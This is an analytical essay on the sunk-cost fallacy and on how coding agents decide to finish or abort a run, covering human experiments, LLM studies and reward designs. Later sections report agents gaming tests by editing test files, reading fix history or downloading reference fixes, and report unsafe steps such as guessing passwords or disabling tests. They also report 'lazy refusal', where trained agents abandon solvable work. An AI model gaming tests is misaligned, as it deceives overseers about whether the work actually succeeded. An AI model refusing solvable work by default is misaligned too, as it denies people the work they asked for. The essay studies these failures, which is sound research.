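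The television-dinner question is a cleaner test of the sunk-cost effect. A student has two identical dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. The dinners had the same future value, so the price paid is the obvious reason more students chose the $5 one. But they gave up nothing by choosing it, so the result doesn't show that anyone would give up something valuable because of a sunk cost.

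In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) gave participants a choice with real consequences. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attribute about a third of the sunk cost effect to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

### Why past spending might matter to people

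One explanation comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose someone would enjoy a football game just enough to make up for sitting through a blizzard. With a free ticket, they don't mind whether they go. If they paid $12, staying home feels like a loss of $12, and the blizzard adds less to that loss than it would hurt on its own, so going becomes more attractive.

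Arkes and Blumer think people honor sunk costs mainly to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students whether a printing company should spend $10,000 on a bankrupt competitor's press that was 50% faster than its own and cost half as much to run. When told the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said yes. When told it had spent the money on a new press of its own, 53% did. The sunk cost led some people to turn down a replacement. A coding agent might similarly keep patching its first attempt when a different approach would be better.

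Economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester chose the $100 ski trip about as often as psychology students, roughly a third of the time. This is weak evidence that teaching doesn't help, because the free-trip version suggests that the question partly measures something other than the sunk-cost effect.

### Reasons to continue that resemble the fallacy

Often, the more someone has spent on a project, the less work remains. In another question from Arkes and Blumer, an airline has spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the project. When the airline had not started the project and could spend its last $1 million on a plane that radar can't detect, only 10 of 60 students would go ahead.

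A plane that costs $1 million in total is probably worse than one that costs $10 million, so Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 people would go ahead. This version removed the difference in quality but made the remaining cost ten times as high. No version changed only the past spending. Conlon and Garland raised a similar objection in the 1990s, arguing that studies had confused sunk costs with how close a project was to completion.

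This difference could account for much of the result. In a separate group, students asked about the nearly finished plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, and those asked about the $1 million proposal gave it 34%. At 41%, spending $1 million to finish the first plane breaks even if success brings in about $2.4 million. At 34%, spending $10 million on a new plane breaks even if success brings in about $29 million. The sunk cost may have raised the estimate for the unfinished plane, as Arkes and Blumer suggest, or students may have reasonably judged that a nearly finished project was more likely to succeed.

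Past work can also be evidence about whether to continue. If buses run exactly every 20 minutes, someone who has waited 15 minutes has at most 5 left and a better reason to wait than when they arrived. If the service may have stopped for the night, each minute without a bus is a reason to leave. Similarly, if a coding agent has used 40 steps, they are a good reason to continue if they narrowed the bug down to one function, and a good reason to quit if they ruled out every idea it had.

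Quitting may also make other people trust a decision-maker less. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found, across three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, that participants trusted decision-makers who escalated their commitment more than those who didn't, and entrusted them with 29% more money. A manager who expects this response may be right to continue a project that loses a little money. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a low payoff for aborting, which the finish-or-quit cutoff already includes.

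### Language models in the executive's chair

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran four experiments totaling 6,500 trials with one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The first repeated Staw's design in 2,000 trials. The table shows the average share of the $20 million that went to the division with the earlier investment.

| Who made the first choice | Division had declined | Division had recovered |
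|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more when it had chosen those divisions itself. This is the opposite of Staw's result. The prompt also included a warning that the model's job depended on good judgment, but only when the model had made the first choice, so the warning may explain the small difference. The case is famous and dates from the 1970s, so it may have been in o4-mini's training data, along with the lesson that executives should cut their losses.

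In the second experiment, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never supported putting more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money out of a failing division only 13% of the time, compared with 86% for a successful one. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, and they cast doubt on how the researchers classified the answers.

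In the third experiment, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. The reported escalation rate was 46% in 249 discussions where one copy had the final say, and 99% in 251 discussions between equals. This is the paper's most striking result, but the related figures are inconsistent. The average share for the consumer division is 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, so the combined average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.49. The paper also gives about 68 as the expected number of escalations in each group if the arrangement made no difference, but according to the reported counts, 68 is the expected number of discussions without escalation. If the researchers swapped the labels for escalation and no escalation, equals escalated in only 2 of 251 discussions.

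In the fourth experiment, the model played a finance executive under heavy pressure. The executive had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and more than 60% in nearly every trial.

Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but they didn't run a version without the pressures, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The stock options alone would give the executive a selfish reason to support the division, whatever the company had spent on it. At least half of the answers were either 64.61% or 83.60%. Two thousand trials measure the response to this prompt precisely, but they are little evidence of how the model would respond to others.

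None of the four experiments varied how much the company had already spent while keeping everything else the same. The first is reasonably good evidence that o4-mini doesn't escalate just because it made the original choice. The other three can't separate a sunk-cost effect from the other pressures and differences in the prompts.

### Sunk costs in a larger set of biases

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests written for sunk costs. They come from a 2024 collection of 30,000 test cases by Malberg and colleagues, who surveyed a wide range of biases in the models of the time. Each test has two versions, one with something that might trigger the bias and one without, and the model answers both on a scale from 0 to 100%.

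The main results combine sunk costs with three other biases: anchoring on an irrelevant number, ignoring base rates and preferring the status quo. On average, the trigger shifted answers by −4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. These averages don't show the size or direction of the sunk-cost effect, because a large shift for one bias can hide a small or opposite shift for another. Prompts meant to reduce this group of biases made them slightly worse.

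Changing the models' activations directly reduced biased answers by 26–32% across all the biases studied. For Qwen, doing this for the group of biases that includes sunk costs lowered scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 points. A developer would need to know that an agent has a harmful sunk-cost bias before accepting such a loss.

The studies by Barkett et al. and Huang et al. gave models written scenarios rather than testing them partway through a coding run. Answers to scenarios may not predict behaviour well. Białek et al. cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse effect when they made actual choices.

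### A clean test for a coding agent

An experimenter could isolate the sunk-cost effect by pausing a real run, saving the repository and the conversation, and restoring them as many times as needed. Each copy of the agent would get the same message about the future but a different figure for past spending, and would then choose whether to finish or abort.

Suppose the agent has taken 40 steps and has 10 left, which cost 10 cents each. A solved task is worth $10, a wrong patch costs $10 and aborting pays nothing, so the cutoff is 0.55, as in the running example. The experimenter tells one copy of the agent that the first 40 steps cost 10 cents each, or $4 in total. Another copy is told that they cost 50 cents each, or $20 in total, because the provider charged more until now. The experimenter assigns the past price at random and tells both copies so.

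It is better to vary the price of past steps than their number. An agent told it has taken 200 steps instead of 40 could reasonably conclude that the task is harder than it looks, whereas a randomly assigned price gives no information about the task. Both copies of the agent must also have the same amount of money left for the rest of the run, since under a fixed total budget the copy that had spent more would have less to spend on finishing.

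The test works best on runs close to the cutoff, because a weak bias won't change the decision when the solve probability is 0.95 or 0.05. To find such runs, the experimenter can let the agent finish many times from the same saved state, without showing it any spending figure, and count how often it succeeds. With 100 attempts, the estimated solve probability has a standard error of at most 0.05.

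The evidence for bias is the difference between the copies:

| Finishes after $4 spent | Finishes after $20 spent | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No sign of a sunk-cost effect |
| 90% | 90% | No sign of a sunk-cost effect, but perhaps too much optimism |
| 50% | 70% | Sunk-cost effect |
| 50% | 30% | Reverse effect, which is also an error |

This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct cutoff. The agent may overestimate its chances or value the option to quit later, but these affect both copies equally. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% reliably, the experimenter would need about 390 decisions for each spending figure. They should come from many different tasks, because repeating a single prompt would give a precise result for that prompt only. Each decision takes one model call, so this part of the test takes much less compute than complete coding runs.

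The bias can also be measured as a shift in the agent's cutoff, the solve probability at which it is equally likely to finish or quit. If the cutoff is 0.55 after the agent has spent $4 but 0.45 after it has spent $20, the extra spending has lowered the cutoff by 0.10. That shift would be expensive, because finishing a run with a solve probability of 0.45 loses $2 on average in this example.

Two additions would help explain any effect. The experimenter could ask some copies to estimate their chance of success before they decide. If the copies that had used more compute gave higher estimates, as the students did for the radar-proof plane, the bias would be at least partly in the forecast. To test for the responsibility effect that Staw reported, the experimenter could also tell half of the copies that another agent had done the earlier work, while giving all of them the same code and summary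 of what happened.

The prompt should not mention sunk costs, since a model may give the textbook answer without following the principle during ordinary work. For the same reason, the test is worth repeating with no explicit question and the spending shown on a routine cost display, to see whether the agent aborts in the next few steps.

### Long failing runs are not enough

Without such a comparison, the length of failed runs is poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because an unbiased agent can also spend longer on failures than on successes. In the earlier search example, the best policy was to quit after 28 steps without a solution. Under this policy, every failed run takes 28 steps, while successful runs average about 11. Failures are therefore about two and a half times as long, even though the agent never treats compute already used as a reason to continue.

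Agents can also run too long for reasons unrelated to the compute they have already used. They may be too optimistic about their chances of success or how much more compute the task will take, or the benchmark may not penalize token use or wrong patches. These problems need different remedies. Hiding past compute use from the agent would remove a bias caused by seeing that figure, but it wouldn't help an agent that is too optimistic or has no reason to stop.

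## Training agents to stop

Training can give an agent a reason to stop that it otherwise lacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the score is often 1 if the patch passes the task's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Stopping early then never earns more than continuing, as on a benchmark that counts only solved tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' persistence on blocked tasks to training for task completion, but it doesn't compare agents trained with different rewards.

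### How the reward sets the abort point

Suppose training pays A for an abort and R for a solved task, and charges L for a wrong patch and c for each step. An agent that has fully learned this reward, and chooses only between finishing and quitting, aborts when its solve probability is below

(A + L + cK)/(R + L).

This is the finish-or-quit cutoff with training payoffs instead of real ones. If the developer sets A or c wrongly, the agent learns the wrong cutoff. As before, continuing is worthwhile at lower probabilities of success when the agent can abort later.

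*TIAR* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that can abstain from answering a question. A reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the cutoff at 0.5, whatever the mix of questions. *TIAR* replaces the 0 with a reward that depends on how often the model's sampled attempts at the question succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The cutoff is still 0.5, but the difference in reward between abstaining and answering is larger on very easy and very hard questions. The success rate measures the question's difficulty, so this reward doesn't teach a model to recognise a bad attempt at an easy question.

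### Three ways to reward an abort

The effect on early and late aborts depends on how the reward treats time. Take the running example, with R = 1 and L = 1, and three possible rewards:

- Free steps: an abort earns 0 at any time, and steps cost nothing.
- Priced steps: an abort earns 0, and every step costs 0.01, including those before an abort.
- Shrinking reward: steps cost nothing, but an abort earns 0.4 at the start and 0.01 less after each step.

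They give the following finish-or-quit cutoffs:

| Point in the run | Free steps | Priced steps | Shrinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps taken, 30 left | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 30 steps taken, 10 left | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90 steps taken, 10 left | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

If steps are free, the agent has no reason to abort before the end, as in the earlier case of free tokens. It gives up on few solvable tasks but saves no compute. Davidov and colleagues define a reward of this kind for mathematical reasoning and use the size of the abort reward to control how often the model abstains. They also had to change the standard training penalty for drifting away from the original model. The original model never produces the abort token, so the penalty is undefined for that token, and they calculate it over the other tokens only.

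When the training reward subtracts a penalty for each step, early aborts save the most, and steps already taken don't affect the decision to continue. This reward is right if the penalty matches the real cost of a step, but a wrong penalty can do a lot of harm. In the earlier search example, where a step really costs 0.01, the agent should quit after 28 fruitless steps. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.02 would quit after 8. False aborts would rise from 12% to 33% of runs, and the real value of a run would fall from 0.16 to 0.09.

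For runs of exactly 40 steps, the shrinking abort reward is equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 per step, because an abort after t steps earns 0.01 × (40 − t), the same as the penalty it avoids on the remaining steps. The two schemes differ for longer or shorter runs. After 90 steps, an abort earns −0.5, so the agent continues at any solve probability above 0.25, although the correct cutoff is 0.55. Training has then created a sunk-cost effect, since the steps already taken make the agent more willing to continue. If the developer keeps the abort reward from going below zero, the cutoff falls no lower than 0.50.

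On short tasks, the agent instead gives up too early. If a task takes 10 steps, the agent should stop at the start only if its solve probability is below 0.55, but an abort reward of 0.4 leads it to stop below 0.70. An agent with a solve probability of 0.6 would then abandon a run with an expected value of 0.10.

### Learning to give up on everything

These cutoffs apply to an agent that has finished learning, but training may never produce one. Suppose an untrained agent solves 30% of its tasks and can't tell which ones it will solve. With a penalty for each step, finishing every 40-step run gives an average reward of −0.8, while aborting every run immediately gives 0. Training therefore pushes the agent towards aborting every run, which would leave it no solved tasks to learn from.

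*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this problem as "lazy refusal" in agents that search for answers to questions, since refusing is much easier than a search with many steps. To counter it, the paper measures how often a model trained without the option to refuse gets each question right, and gives a smaller reward for refusing questions that this model can answer. It then adjusts the measured success rates to favour attempting the question. If the model being trained still refuses too often in a batch of questions, the refusal reward falls further. This last reduction limits the number of refusals, but it doesn't show the model which of them were mistakes.

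*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from failing tools, gives no extra reward for a correct abstention. A completed task earns 1, less 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3 for the required actions the agent got right, however many steps it took. Both rewards fall if the agent keeps repeating the same call. The length penalty encourages the agent to finish solvable tasks quickly, but an agent on a hopeless task loses nothing by continuing unless it keeps repeating a call. *Bench2Robust* therefore doesn't claim that the reward teaches its agents to abstain. It relies on separate constraints that tell them to stop once they have tried every available path.

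### When the reward also pays for gaming the tests

Training rewards usually come from tests, and a patch can pass tests without solving the task. Let g be the probability of such a pass in a run that would otherwise fail. In a share g of those runs, the agent then earns R instead of losing L, so the rewarded value of going on rises by (1 − p)g(R + L). If F is the cutoff without gaming, and gaming takes no extra steps, the agent now aborts only below

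(F − g)/(1 − g).

With 30 steps left in the running example, F is 0.65:

| Chance of a gamed pass in a failing run (g) | Abort cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 or more | The agent never aborts |

At g = 0.5, a run with a solve probability of 0.4 receives an average training reward of 0.1. If a gamed patch is as harmful as any other wrong patch, the run's average value to the developer is -0.5. Raising the abort reward could correct the cutoff for one value of g, but training also rewards gaming, so g is likely to rise and lower the cutoff again.

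Gaming is common enough for this to matter. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, reports how often agents took shortcuts before its developers added defences. The rates were 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the repository's history, which can contain the fix; 2.4% to 19.4% for editing test files; and 1.9% for downloading the reference fix. These rates don't measure g directly, because some of the agents might have solved the task without the shortcut. The developers then collapsed the history into a single commit, blocked network access, and withheld the tests until grading.

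*ImpossibleBench* comes closer to measuring g, because an agent can pass its altered tasks only by gaming the tests. If an agent gamed a training reward as often as GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests (54%), its cutoff with 30 steps left would fall from 0.65 to 0.24. In another version, Zhong and colleagues changed one expected value in each task's tests, and GPT-5 passed 76%. An agent that gamed its training reward that often would have no reason to abort. These rates are only a rough guide to g in training, because an agent may behave differently on a task that is hard but possible.

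The cheating rate depended on the setting. With looser instructions, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests rose from 54% to 66%. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on ordinary tasks rose only from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests to prevent cheating also lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss, though agents could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

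### Offering an exit without training

GPT-5 cheated much less in *ImpossibleBench* when an added instruction, without any training, let it flag a task for a human. Chen and colleagues tested a similar exit on tasks that were solvable until the researchers introduced a fault into the computing environment, such as making the source code read-only. For each fault, they defined what the agent had to observe before it had enough evidence to act, and used a program to find the step at which it had observed this. In faults that block the task until someone outside intervenes, 98.6% of runs across eight models reached that step. Agents reached it after an average of about 7.5 of the 80 permitted steps, across the faults for which it was defined.

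Still, 34.0% of the blocked runs used up their whole budget. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for passing the problem to a human, this share fell to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence was available, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents could already end a run by reporting an unverified result, but the tool made it clear that leaving the task unfinished was acceptable.

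The tool also led agents to hand over a few runs that would have recovered, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it. The evidence in these tasks is unusually clear because a refused command shows the agent what is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood a bug gets no such message, so an exit tool may help less in ordinary failing runs.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also gives agents an explicit action for abandoning infeasible tasks, but it uses the resulting scores to choose the software around the model rather than to train the model.

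### Teaching an agent to submit sooner

Fine-tuning on examples can teach an agent when to stop, without a reward. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues used it to teach Qwen3.6-27B the twice-passed rule, which submits a patch once it has passed self-tests twice. They took the model's own runs on 115 tasks and cut them where the rule would have stopped, which gave 215 examples where the correct next action was to submit. To keep the rest of the model's behaviour the same, they added 896 examples from earlier points in the runs, with the model's actual next reply as the correct answer. They call this method stop distillation.

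On 256 other tasks, with no outside rule to stop them, the fine-tuned agents cost 30.0% less to run than the original, and their solve rate was 1.2 percentage points lower. These are averages over six training runs with different random seeds. The saving is reliable, but the change in solve rate ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points, so the results don't establish that the loss is below 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents on altered examples to find out which part of the training mattered:

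| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| No stop examples | Cost rose by 9.0% |
| Stops at random earlier steps | 2.2% of tasks solved |
| Stops timed as in another run, away from a passing test | 14.6 points fewer solved than with the correct stops |

The agent trained on random stops had learned to give up at almost any point. When it was allowed to stop only at points in recorded runs where the tests passed, it lost only 0.3 points. Nearly all the loss came from submitting at other times.

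Hidden tests show when a patch first becomes correct, but labels based on them can teach an agent to stop at the wrong time. On recorded runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, stopping at the first passing self-test with a correct patch would have raised the solve rate by 0.6 points, whereas an agent trained to imitate those stops lowered it by 3.9 points on the same runs. Two runs can look alike to the agent when a self-test passes, even though only one patch is correct, so it can't learn to stop only on the correct one.

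Instructions reduced the cost much less than training did. Telling the original agent to submit once the relevant tests passed saved 8.4%, and asking it whether to submit changed the cost by less than 1%. But a trained agent also copies the faults of the rule it learned. In SWE-agent, the fine-tuned agent saved 56.9% of the cost and lost 3.2 points, about as much as the rule itself.

One set of labels did take compute into account. It marked a stop as correct if the tokens saved were worth more than any later repair, with a solved task valued at a million tokens. No possible saving was that large, so the tokens saved never outweighed a repair. Every version of this training taught the agent when to submit a patch, but not when to abort a failing run.

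### Learning from evidence instead of length

The random-stop experiment shows how easily an agent can learn the wrong reason to stop. An agent may also learn to stop based on how long it has been running, because the stopping point in a training example always comes after a long stretch of continuing. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in medical diagnosis. A model follows a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides after each answer whether the doctor has enough information for a diagnosis.

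Liu and colleagues looked for answers that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They labelled the conversation up to and including each such answer as a place to stop. Then they replaced the last question and answer with another pair that left the chance below 30%, and labelled that version as a place to continue. The two versions are equally long, so a model can't tell them apart by length. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

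A small Qwen model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. When trained on the paired examples, it tended to stop just after the decisive answer. On skin conditions, which were not in its training data, the model trained on paired examples and explanations still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse. Further reinforcement learning made the conversations longer, and in a similar experiment on mathematics it did not improve accuracy.

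On 102 test conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the model also trained on explanations. Liu and colleagues found signs that the explanations helped the model form more general internal representations, but the test set was small.

*CaRT* covers only the case where a model stops because it knows enough to answer. A coding version could pair two runs that are identical until the output of one command, which rules out the agent's last good idea in one run and supports it in the other. This would teach the agent to abort in response to evidence, but each pair would need many continuations to measure the probability of solving the task after each output.

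### Training a forecast of failure

A developer can train the agent to forecast a run's outcome and remaining cost, then apply a cutoff to the forecast, instead of training it to decide when to stop. *BAGEN* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a run of a puzzle game could still succeed within its budget, which raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. The model's predicted ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

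Reinforcement learning failed completely when the model wasn't fine-tuned first. The model either gave answers in an invalid format or answered "impossible" every time, another case of training that ends in giving up on everything. High accuracy in judging feasibility can also be misleading. A Llama model trained on the same game judged feasibility correctly 79% of the time, but none of its cost ranges contained the true value.

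The training helped little with coding. On SWE-bench, the trained Qwen model gave a valid answer only 53% of the time and judged feasibility correctly 29% of the time. Skills learned on one task also transferred poorly to others, keeping only 17–36% of the reward.

Liang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for coding runs. Because the monitor leaves the agent unchanged, they could test it by replaying runs, which would not work for a fine-tuned agent. Training on the outcomes of 4,867 tasks raised a single monitor's average AUROC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.49 to 0.61 in comparisons between moments at similar levels of spending.

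### Giving the agent probabilities and prices

A model may also make poor decisions because it has to infer both the probabilities and the trade-off from rewards alone. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether stating the probabilities helps. In their simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can check a box, which reduces the value of the prize, or commit to one. Given the probability for each box, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94 of 100 cases, compared with 23 without the probabilities. When it had the probabilities but answered without reasoning first, it followed the best strategy in only 20.

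In the coding task, the model has to load a data file without being told its value separator, quotation character or header layout. The filename gives clues. The model can test one of these properties at a time, or write code based on a guess and run it to see whether it works. Each test and each code run multiplies the final reward by a number of at most 1.

Whether the agent should guess or test first depends on how much each action reduces the reward. Suppose only one property is unknown, the most likely guess is right 67% of the time, and a failed code run reveals the answer. A test multiplies the reward by 0.9. If a code run multiplies it by 0.95, guessing first gives an average reward of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for testing first. If a code run multiplies it by 0.66, testing first is slightly better, at 0.594 compared with 0.586.

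Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to make this distinction. It always tested at least one property before running any code, at every ratio of prices. Ding and colleagues then trained a tiny separate model to predict the file's format from its name, and gave those probabilities to the main model:

| Model | Reward without training | Reward after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
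| No stated probabilities | 0.229 | 0.259 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.240 | 0.268 |

With stated probabilities, the model tested more and guessed less as the penalty for failed code rose. After training, the gain in reward was only 3.5%, and the task is far simpler than repairing a real repository. The equivalent for a coding agent deciding whether to abort would be to state its probability of solving the task, the expected number of steps left and their price. That probability is much harder to estimate than a file's format.

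Of these experiments, this is the clearest case of training a model with a penalty for each coding action, but the model has no option to abort. None of the experiments trains a coding agent with both a reward for aborting and a penalty for every step. Adding an abort that earns 0 to the reward of Ding and colleagues would not be enough, because a wrong answer also earns 0, and discounting 0 leaves it at 0. The model would therefore lose nothing by running another test on a file it cannot solve. If a penalty for each test were subtracted from the reward instead, each additional test on such a file would lower the total, so the model would earn the most by quitting immediately.
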